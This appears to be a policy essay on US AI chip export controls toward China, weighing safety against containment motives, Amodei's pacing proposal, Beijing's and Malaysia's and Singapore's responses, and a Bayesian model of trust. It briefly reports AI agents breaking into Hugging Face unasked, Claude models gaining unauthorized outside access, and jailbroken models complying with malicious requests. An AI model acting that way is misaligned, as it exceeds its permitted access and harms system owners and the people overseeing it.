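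### Chips give leverage for a later agreement

China wants advanced chips, so the United States could offer to relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous AI development. This would work only if China values the chips more than its freedom to develop AI as it likes. The United States must also be willing to sell the chips, and must ask for safety measures in return.

The record so far gives some reason for doubt. Washington has used chip restrictions as leverage in trade talks, and Beijing has limited imports of chips that Washington was willing to sell. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from further developing advanced AI.

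The leverage argument also conflicts with the argument about time. If the United States traded chips for an agreement, r would rise. A government that will never sell chips keeps its lead but has less to offer in negotiations.

In his June essay, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies share chips freely among themselves and deny them to adversaries, while admitting other countries that meet its standards. One of those standards is rejecting AI-powered repression. To join, China would therefore have to change how it governs as well as how it develops AI, which its government would probably find much harder to accept than a limit on training runs.

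### Compute is the easiest input to count and govern

Chips are easier to count than data or algorithms, and Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He thinks the controls are simple and mostly work. In June 2026 he grouped them with transparency laws as measures that kept options open while the evidence of danger was still incomplete.

The safety argument for chip controls depends on the number of chips remaining a good guide to what a developer can build. Rendall and colleagues doubt that this will hold in the long run, because better algorithms may let people build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, on widely available hardware. They also point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles.

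Even if the premise is true, it gives no reason to limit China's chips in particular. A regulator could use the same measure to limit training in California.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, combines most of these arguments. It describes two scenarios for the competition in 2028, when the company expects AI to be transforming economies and the military balance. In the first, Washington has tightened the controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American lab makes a large advance, China does not match it until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has failed to act and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China gains ground by adopting AI quickly at home and selling cheap AI services abroad, and its military hackers have better tools.

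Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead when it published the paper. A six-month lead would grow to 12 months by January 2028 only if Chinese labs progressed at about 0.7 times the American pace, and to 24 months only if they progressed at about 0.1 times that pace.

To widen the lead, Anthropic wants the government to stop smuggling, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and block the use of foreign data centres. The November 2026 rule has since restricted that use. Anthropic also wants action against "distillation attacks", in which Chinese labs use fake accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them. Finally, it wants the government to promote exports of American AI.

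None of these measures would require American labs to slow down. In the favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, whereas it would be shrinking if labs were using it to pause. Anthropic does write that the lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules and norms, and those rules could include a pause. But the paper's plan for gaining a lead is much more detailed than its plan for using it.

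Anthropic's evidence on Chinese safety practice comes from other organisations' research. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) risks. It also cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. When the Center used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. In an assessment published in April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about CBRN weapons far more often than leading American models did. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs often publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, which allows anyone to remove the safeguards.

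The large difference in refusals supports the worry about misuse. It is weaker evidence about loss of control, because a model that refuses to help terrorists may still act against its developers' intentions. The publication figures measure only openness, since a lab may run tests it does not publish. Labs can also improve their safeguards without buying more chips, so this evidence supports making sales conditional on safeguards at least as well as it supports a ban. Anthropic would gain commercially if these competitors fell behind, which is a reason to check its claims.

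Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but argues that they are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead in capabilities. It reasons that such a lead gives Washington influence over safety practices elsewhere and leverage over Beijing. This is plausible, since a country far behind has more to gain from a deal that gives it access to technology. But it may also fear that an agreement would make its inferiority permanent, and the leader has less need to offer anything. Anthropic gives no historical example of a large technological lead producing this kind of cooperation.

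### Do the controls feed a race?

Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe think the controls make one more likely. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence could end in American defeat, in war, or in the loss of human control over AI. Governments that fear a rival's decisive advantage may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Rendall and colleagues do not think China is clearly racing yet, but warn that it may feel compelled to if Americans keep treating it as a competitor in a race.

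Transformer, a publication about AI policy, similarly argues against the race narrative. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI across the economy and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. China's latest five-year plan mentions AGI only cautiously. Transformer also found no concerted move by Beijing to centralize compute, a step the publication considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project. The Chinese lab Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

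American companies, however, have found the race with China useful. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing, warned that it would let China take the lead. Transformer also recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that one official later dismissed this as a sales pitch. The philanthropy formerly called Open Philanthropy has funded both sides of the dispute. It is Transformer's main funder, and it also funded CSET and RAND, two of the research organisations that, in Transformer's view, shaped the Biden administration's approach.

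This evidence makes it doubtful that Beijing has a crash programme to build superintelligence. It is less clear what China would do with more chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, told Transformer that China's focus on applications suits its strengths. Transformer also reports her view that betting everything on scale would not make sense for labs with fewer chips and less money. If she is right, the controls may be one reason China is not racing to build superintelligence, and their supporters could count that as a success.

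Advocates can also support the controls while opposing the race. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi agrees with Amodei about not selling chips to China but rejects his adversarial framing and his commitment to racing. In practice, supporting the controls is hard to separate from supporting the race. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, Zvi (2025) criticized the Trump administration's chip policy and wrote that a government prioritizing the race should at least try to win it. In a comment, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this an example of "jumping down the slippery slope", a mistake he described as common in the safety community.

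### Do they antagonize the state whose cooperation is needed?

A measure that makes Beijing less willing to accept limits on AI could reduce safety overall. Effective Altruism Forum user alesziegler raised a version of this worry in a discussion of the H200 decision, arguing that if the United States uses measures against China that it normally reserves for pariah states, China and others have less reason to behave in ways that would spare them such measures. People who share this worry would rather negotiate first and impose controls only if China refuses an agreement.

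The researcher Zilan Qian objected to the label in a post called "Why We Shouldn't Call Export Controls 'AI Safety'". A reply, *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, summarizes her argument that Americans damage the cause of AI safety in China by presenting the controls as a safety measure. Qian described American researchers who assumed that Chinese colleagues would want to help with work on export controls.

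Some safety advocates who support the controls accept that they benefit some and disadvantage others, and that people who agree that only a few actors should control powerful AI will still disagree about which ones. They also accept that the controls somewhat hamper cooperation, but think the controls are still worthwhile. They argue that different organisations can work on controls and on engagement, and that some engagement on safety frameworks has succeeded while the controls were in force. They also argue that Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe, whatever they think of the US government.

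The reply even casts doubt on whether safety currently requires limits on Chinese frontier models. It suggests restricting all chip sales while giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous uses. This is the opposite of the November rule's approach, and it would let the United States cut off a dangerous project without stopping ordinary development.

Some evidence suggests that supporting the controls does not make Chinese readers dismiss everything else a safety advocate writes. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that in January 2026, the day after Amodei published the essay in which he called for an end to chip sales, the Chinese technology account AI Era gave its readers a faithful and respectful summary of it. A government may be more wary than a media account, however, because it has to rely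 on the other side when it signs an agreement.

### Do they speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics also object that the controls push China to replace American technology. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls deepen the shortage that drives China to acquire AI capabilities, and so strengthen its incentives to do so. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the Biden-era restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that US export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI.

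Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls, through programmes such as Made in China 2025. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It blames the narrow gap between American and Chinese models on smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. It answers the argument that scarcity will make Chinese researchers more inventive by saying that finding better algorithms also takes compute.

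The earlier spending shows that China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have added to the effort. Both sides could be right if the controls slow China now and strengthen its chip industry later. Amodei accepted in the ChinaTalk interview that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. He did not think this mattered much, because he expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030 at the latest. If he is right about the timing, such a policy could still be worthwhile. If the most dangerous systems arrive in the late 2030s, the United States may by then have lost its lead and given up its influence over China's chip supply.

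### A careful rival and a close ally

Two hypothetical cases help show how much each argument depends on the rival being China. The first is a rival that is as careful with AI as the leader, and the second is a follower that is an ally.

| Argument for denying chips | Rival as careful as the leader | Follower is an ally |
|---|---|---|
| Time to slow down | Fails if the leader can trust the rival to pause too | Applies if the ally would not pause |
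| Less racing | Survives | Applies |
| Weak safeguards | Fails | Applies only to careless developers |
| Repression | Survives | Applies only if the ally is repressive |
| Leverage | Weaker, because the rival already wants safety | Applies if the ally refuses an agreement |
| Compute is easy to count | Survives | Applies, and to the leader as well |

If a careful rival paused whenever the leader did, r would be zero during the pause and the leader would not need a lead. The argument about racing still holds even when developers are careful because, as Rendall and colleagues note, fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners.

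Allies are a harder case for supporters of the present controls. If a French lab came within a month of the frontier and would not pause, the arguments about time and racing would both support denying it chips. Amodei wants allies to share chips freely. He can defend this on safety grounds if they also adopt common rules, as he proposes, but China could in principle adopt the same rules. China's repression is a clearer reason to treat it differently from France. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* counts human rights abuses as a safety problem, but a government can commit them with AI that works as intended.

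## How have China and other restricted states read these reasons?

China's government has treated the chip controls as an attempt to hold back its development since they began. It responded in much the same way in September 2026 to an essay by Dario Amodei that proposed slowing AI down for safety and also supported the controls. Some Chinese officials and scholars who distrust American motives still think AI is dangerous. Washington placed Malaysia and Singapore under new licence requirements in November 2026 because it feared that chips sent there would end up in China. Their governments have complained mainly about costs and unclear rules, and both are helping with enforcement.

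### Beijing's position since 2022

The day after BIS issued the first controls, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to block Chinese companies and keep its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi Jinping told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were engaged in the "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. When BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, China's commerce ministry accused Washington of overstretching the concept of national security. The next day it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and munitions.

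Beijing now routinely complains about the overstretching of national security, and Xi repeated the complaint in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026. This is a narrower charge than containment. China's own export control law permits restrictions for national security, so Beijing cannot easily object to them in principle. It objects that Washington treats ordinary commerce as a security matter. In theory, Beijing could therefore accept some chip controls as genuine security measures.

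Two Chinese ministries responded to the remote access rule on 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced it. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's laws to govern conduct abroad. He said the United States was suppressing China's high-tech industries and interfering with normal trade between China and other countries. His reported remarks do not address the dangers that BIS had listed.

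Guo also complained that the rule went against understandings between the two governments. The commerce ministry agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on going its own way, but hoped to resolve the dispute through consultation. The ministry presumably thinks the United States might still change the terms. Bessent's remark about using the H20 restriction as leverage had given Beijing some reason to think so.

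Such statements are poor evidence of what Beijing believes about American motives, because Beijing would condemn the rule even if it thought Washington sincerely feared Chinese weapons.

Beijing probably believes what it says about containment and also finds it useful in bargaining. American statements gave it good grounds for that belief. Sullivan called for as large a lead as possible, and BIS wrote in 2024 that export controls could impede China's chip industry. A Chinese official could have reached Xi's conclusion from American documents alone. Xi also presented that conclusion to a domestic audience, with which he had nothing to negotiate, although state media published his remarks and he must have expected foreigners to read them.

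### A safety proposal that included the controls

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Puel noted how far Amodei had moved since January, when he thought slowing down was essentially impossible (*Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, 2026).

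Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was that, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

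His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law might prevent such agreements. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

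Under this kind of pacing, companies would not halt training but would take enough time to make their models safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He promised that coordinated pacing would give companies this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

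Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes Amodei as writing that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian regimes. To keep that lead, Amodei wanted the United States not to sell China AI chips or the machines that make them, and to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes his reason, that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would run the risks of misalignment that American companies were preventing, and that even if they escaped those risks, they could use AI to dominate democracies militarily.

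For Amodei, the controls and the pacing belong together because a lead gives the leader time to slow down. A reader in Beijing could reasonably take the same passage to mean that American companies would slow down only while they stayed ahead, and that China would meanwhile have fewer chips.

The third step makes the combination harder to defend. If China agreed to pace its own projects and outsiders could verify it, American companies would not need a lead in order to slow down. Amodei (2026) would keep the controls anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he described the third step as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He would keep them because verification might fail, and because he fears what a repressive government would do with powerful AI even if it worked perfectly. But China would then be accepting a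 limit on its AI development without getting chips in return, which removes the bargain that some safety advocates had hoped the controls would make possible.

### Beijing's reply and the grounds for disbelief

On 14 September, a journalist asked Guo about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. Guo replied that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper its global governance. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, described Beijing as dismissing the calls for a slowdown. But Guo was responding to how Amodei had described China, and he did not deny that AI might need to develop more slowly.

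Chinese analysts went further. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) concluded that the American executives wanted to maintain their dominance of the market. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, so the experts it chose to quote are not a representative sample of Chinese opinion, but their arguments are specific enough to examine.

They pointed first to Anthropic's spending on compute. The company had signed deals worth $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale, was paying SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month, and had committed more than $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business over ten years. Global Times argued that a company that believed in slowing down would act on that belief. OpenAI had also endorsed the idea within days of releasing GPT-6 Astra.

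This assumes that a sincere company would slow down alone. Amodei asked for coordination because he expected competitors to overtake any company that did so. A company can also buy compute to serve customers without training stronger models any faster. Still, the purchases show that Anthropic had given up very little for his proposal. Puel said no AI lab had committed itself to such measures on its own before, but considered them modest. By November, Amodei could report that the evaluators had started work and that Anthropic had taken first steps towards the legislation he was proposing. Having evaluators makes it easier to check a promise to slow down, but does not itself slow development.

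The analysts' second reason was financial. Amodei's essay appeared the day after Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public became known. The company hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, said that talk of a slowdown could make weaker revenue growth look like responsible leadership. He thought the leading companies were trying to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University added that established companies could afford more testing and audits more easily than newcomers.

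The timing is suggestive, but it fits Amodei's account equally well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack only in late August. Liu's point about the cost of testing is sound, but it applies to any such regulation, whatever its sponsor intends. The cost would also affect small American companies as much as Chinese ones, so it suggests a wish to limit competition in general and is weak evidence of a wish to contain China.

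The last objection was that Amodei's essay supported export controls against China. Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said that demands framed as safety exposed a desire to preserve the American advantage. This objection is much stronger than the other two because it does not depend on guessing what Amodei privately wants. Amodei wrote that the American lead should last, and he named measures to protect it. Even if his fears are entirely sincere, those measures would preserve the American advantage over China.

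The concern for safety may still have been sincere. The first two steps of Amodei's plan would bind American companies before anyone asked China to do anything, and someone who only wanted to contain China would have no reason to propose them. Global Times itself reported that he wanted China to accept "similar restrictions" on the pace of development. His proposal treated the two countries roughly equally on pace but favored the US on chips, and Chinese commentators focused on the chips.

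Some of them also made claims that would be hard to disprove. The experts in Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, argued that the executives who wanted a slowdown and the officials who refused one both aimed to contain China. If both choices show the same intention, no US decision about the pace of AI can count as evidence against it, though an offer to relax the chip controls still could. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst quoted by Qi, made a more testable claim when he predicted that "no company will actually slow down".

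American politicians made the Chinese reading more plausible that week. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) reports that President Trump, asked about slowing down or regulating the industry, said that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress would not take the lead in regulating AI safety, and warned against losing the country's edge over China. Both men disagreed with Amodei about the slowdown, but an observer in Beijing would have heard all three say that the United States should keep its lead.

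### Similar charges from Americans

Several American critics found the same weaknesses in the essay. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that people should "stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic" and called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that protect it from competition. Global Times quoted him with approval, but Sacks had very different reasons for his view. He wanted American companies to move fast and had defended selling older chips to China as a way to stay ahead.

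Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, was preparing to go public, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf used largely the same evidence as the Chinese analysts, but his argument that the public should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power does not depend on China.

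Shultz came closer to the Chinese position. He welcomed the outside evaluators but thought Amodei was inflaming relations with the country whose help the United States most needs on AI safety. He objected that Amodei had implied, without evidence, that people in China do not care about losing control of AI. He also objected that, just after American companies' models had misbehaved, Amodei claimed the companies were "carefully preventing" a loss of control. Shultz considered distillation, as Amodei describes it, a commercial problem for Anthropic and not a threat to national security.

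Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot stop developing AI while China continues, but he argues that Amodei never says what it means to lead in AI, or how a small advantage in models would produce military domination. He also argues that Amodei's essay contradicts itself, because it warns that AI systems might escape human control but treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state when it discusses China. If Bauschard is right, a large American lead could be dangerous too, and Beijing could see it as a reason to act before it loses the chance.

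These critics share the Chinese analysts' doubts about the proposal, which shows that people can doubt it without defending China. Their agreement is weaker evidence against the proposal than it might seem, because they were all reading the same essay and business news, and Global Times was also reading the American critics.

### Distrusting Washington and fearing AI

Chinese commentators often agree that AI is dangerous but deny that this is why the United States restricts chips.

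Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan University's Center for American Studies, told Chen that AI governance should not become a tool for locking in technological advantages. But his main complaint was that American policy was focusing more on containing China while "safety, governance and long-term risks" risked being pushed aside. He said this rivalry could leave the major powers without basic safeguards. In the same article, Chen listed Anthropic's report of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and OpenAI's warning about the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. State media evidently believed these American disclosures but doubted the policy that Amodei drew from similar evidence.

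China's minister of state security published an essay on the dangers of AI the same weekend as Amodei. Rao reports that the minister described six main risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. Most AI safety researchers are concerned with different risks. A government that fears for its own stability may want more control over AI at home, which Amodei considers a danger when an autocracy uses AI to repress its citizens. The essay is therefore good evidence that Beijing takes AI risks seriously, but weaker evidence that it would want the same rules as an American safety advocate.

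Cai Cuihong, also of Fudan, gave a much more detailed account of American policy in an interview with the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026). Cai sees the 2022 controls as aimed at the whole process by which China builds frontier AI, and says that the "small yard" kept growing. In Cai's account, Washington's motives vary by agency and administration. The Defense Department worries about rare but disastrous threats and about China's military, the Commerce Department also has to consider lost sales, and the second Trump administration has been more transactional than Biden's. Cai describes Anthropic as giving greater weight to the safety of frontier models while also wanting to preserve the American strategic advantage, and does not suggest that one aim is a disguise for the other.

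Several of the areas Cai lists for possible cooperation would be familiar to AI safety advocates. The United States and China could develop common ways to test whether a model makes biological and chemical weapons easier to build, or whether AI agents depart from human objectives. They could also notify each other of serious accidents and affirm that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Cai does not expect them to cooperate on advanced chips soon, and does not make lifting the controls a condition for cooperation in other areas. Washington and Beijing have since moved towards an incident hotline, which suggests that Cai's position is not eccentric.

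Company executives have talked more about the effects of the controls than about the motives behind them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told *People's Daily* in 2025 that there was no need to worry about chips, because engineers could make up for weaker ones by connecting many of them. Both men had commercial reasons for what they said. Liang's company needs to buy chips, while Ren's sells them and benefits when customers believe Chinese chips are good enough.

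Official and semi-official statements contain a similar tension. The foreign ministry says the controls suppress Chinese industry, while analysts in Global Times say they cannot stop it. Cai holds a moderate version of both views. In the interview, Cai calls advanced chips China's most conspicuous bottleneck, but also says the controls did not stop models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 from approaching the frontier. Cai expects higher costs at first and some substitution later, and warns that outside pressure will not automatically make Chinese AI stronger. Cai would probably not have volunteered that the controls hurt if the only aim had been to discourage Washington.

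Global Times also presents China's open models as the alternative to American barriers. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones, and that developers had built over 113,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen series. Open models appeal to countries that cannot build their own, and give them a reason to prefer China's account of who is sharing AI and who is hoarding it. Anthropic regards China's release of open models as a danger. The two sides therefore disagree about what counts as responsible behaviour, as well as about each other's sincerity.

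### Malaysia and Singapore under the November rule

The United States sees China as the threat, not the five countries that the November rule brought under licensing. Those countries' governments can accept the American reasons for denying chips to China and still resent the burden this places on them.

Malaysia had a great deal to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion in data centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless told operators on 18 November to comply with the US AI chip rule. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (The Star, 2026) reports that he was also asking Washington what the rule meant, particularly for licences and for data centres that serve third parties.

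BIS had announced the rule two days earlier, and it took effect the next day. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects once Washington had officially communicated the requirements. Malaysia was supposed to help enforce the rule but was still waiting for formal notice of it. A day later, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) carried a call for better guidance for companies. These complaints are about procedure, and Washington could have met most of them by consulting Malaysia first, without changing whom the rule restricts.

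Malaysia accepted that diversion might be a real problem. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026), its government was investigating alleged re-exports and on 1 December asked the United States for a list of the companies importing the chips so that it could stop shipments to other countries. Malaysia would have had little use for the list if it thought the smuggling claims were invented, but the request also put some of the burden of proof on Washington.

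Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set limits on this cooperation. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he told parliament the same day that Malaysia could accept a US condition that American companies send chips they make there only to the United States. He would not accept a condition that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The November rule governs chips entering Malaysia, so Anwar appears to have been talking about the wider trade negotiations. His objection to Washington deciding which other countries Malaysia does business with is close to Beijing's objection to long-arm jurisdiction, but he did not accuse Washington of bad faith.

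By 6 December Anwar was calling the situation "quite worrying" and saying it could affect tens of thousands of workers, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He had begun talks with Singapore on how to respond and wanted a common position from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). That may be hard to get, because the rule names four of ASEAN's eleven members and the others might gain data centre investment that would have gone to Malaysia.

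Singapore concentrated on keeping its own access. Its ministries said on 17 November that they were studying the rule and talking to affected companies and American authorities, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). Their statement also pointed out the exclusion for companies with American headquarters or parents, which lets an American cloud company in Singapore import chips that a local competitor needs a licence for. BIS may find American parent companies easier to hold responsible, but a local competitor could fairly suspect that the exclusion gives American companies a commercial advantage.

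Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses (Ng, *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, 2026). In return, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use AI chips, and said Singapore would act against those that used the city to evade the controls (Tham, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, 2026). The two governments soon agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued access (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026). By 24 November they were working on an enforcement mechanism, while Singapore investigated a local company, Megaspeed International, for possible breaches of Singapore's laws (The Star, *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*,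 2026).

Wong has contradicted the Americans on trade, calling their claims about Singapore's excess capacity "misguided and wrong", so fear of offending Washington may not explain Singapore's mildness about chips. He may instead find the worry about diversion reasonable, or at least expect to get licences by being helpful. Neither would show that Singapore agrees with the United States about what China would do with the chips.

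Anwar was more candid about why Malaysia would go along with American conditions. He told parliament that "we have no other choice" if the country wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. In Suchman's terms, this is support based on self-interest, and it could disappear if Malaysia's interests changed. If Chinese chips became good enough for Malaysia's data centres, the government would have much less to lose by refusing to enforce an American rule, and its choice would reveal more about what it thinks of the American reasons.

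## Why would mixed reasons reduce trust?

Mixed reasons reduce trust mainly because no government can see another's motives. Beijing has to judge the US chip controls by what Washington does, and fear of AI might have led to much the same controls as fear of China. Once US officials or advocates give a strategic reason as well as a safety reason, the strategic one is enough to explain the controls, so they are no longer much evidence of concern about safety. Who gives the reasons also seems to matter. However, the experiments behind these claims mostly concern human rights, sanctions and foreign aid, and some of them suggest that a government can gain trust by admitting self-interest.

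### What conduct reveals about motives

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which a government can send regardless of its intentions, from indices, which observers believe are hard to fake. A government's speech about AI safety is a signal, whereas leaving its own data centres idle would be closer to an index.

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far an act should change an observer's mind. Let p be the observer's initial belief that safety drives a policy. Let s be the probability that a safety-driven state would act in a certain way, and c the probability that a state bent on containment would do the same. After seeing the act, the observer's belief should be

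ps / (ps + (1 − p)c)

The probabilities in this table are purely illustrative.

| Act | Probability if safety drives the policy | Probability if containment does | Belief in safety afterwards, from 30% | Belief in safety afterwards, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that the controls are for safety | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% | 5% |
| Denying chips to the rival while expanding one's own compute | 0.5 | 0.95 | 18% | 3% |
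| Accepting the same limits oneself | 0.4 | 0.05 | 77% | 30% |

For an observer who starts at 30%, the calculation for the second act is (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.15 / 0.815, or about 18%. The 0.5 allows for safety advocates who want a lead so that the leader has time to slow down, and who might well deny chips to a rival and build more data centres at home. The act still counts against the safety explanation because a state seeking containment would almost certainly do it.

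Accepting the same limits is more informative because few states seeking containment would do it. The observer's belief that the state is sincere would then be 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.035), or about 77%. The probability that a sincere state accepts the limits is only 0.4 because it might fear that the other side would cheat. If a state first denied chips while expanding its own compute and later accepted the limits, the observer's belief would end at about 64%, assuming the observer treats the two acts as independent evidence.

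How much a concession changes an observer's belief depends largely on how likely the observer thinks a hostile state would be to make it. A cap on training runs might bind China while leaving the United States with its existing advantage in chips, so a state bent on containment could readily accept the cap. If the observer put the probability of that at 0.3 instead of 0.05, belief would rise only from 30% to 36%. Two governments can therefore reasonably draw different conclusions from the same concession.

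The calculation also treats safety and containment as alternatives, though one government may want both. The observer then needs to know which aim would prevail if they conflicted, and can learn little about that from past conduct if the two aims have not yet conflicted.

### Words and costs

If a state motivated by safety and a state motivated by strategic competition would both make the same statement, hearing it gives other states no reason to change their view of the motive. Admissions of competitive motives are more informative, because a state that wanted to reassure others would usually avoid sounding hostile. Beijing therefore learned more from Sullivan's call for as large a lead as possible than from his later denial of a technology blockade.

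In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) use a formal model to argue that states can reassure each other simply by keeping up a cooperative narrative. The narrative is reassuring because a hostile state could sustain it only by making its real policy in secret, which is harder than making it in public. If they are right, American officials gave up a fairly easy way to reassure other states by speaking so openly about staying ahead of China.

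Governments can also back their words by risking or giving up something they value. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to do this. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment that the public will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by paying in advance for an action such as mobilizing troops. A US law that limited large training runs at home would tie the government's hands, at least until Congress repealed it.

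The chip controls cause American companies to lose sales in China. Accepting those losses shows that Washington has a serious aim, but a state determined to contain China would accept them too. The losses help an observer tell whether the motive is safety or containment only if a state with one motive would find them much harder to bear than a state with the other.

### How much trust cooperation needs

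Distrust can keep two states from cooperating even when both would like to. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out a later version of Kydd's model as a game between two players who do not know each other's intentions.

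A well-meaning player gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only the other does, 0 if neither does, and −1 if it cooperates alone. A hostile player gets 2 for exploiting the other's cooperation and only 1 for cooperating in return, so in a single round it always refuses. Let t be a well-meaning player's belief that the other is well-meaning too and will cooperate. Cooperating is worth 2t − (1 − t) on average, while refusing is worth t. Cooperation is the better choice when

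3t − 1 > t, or t > 1/2

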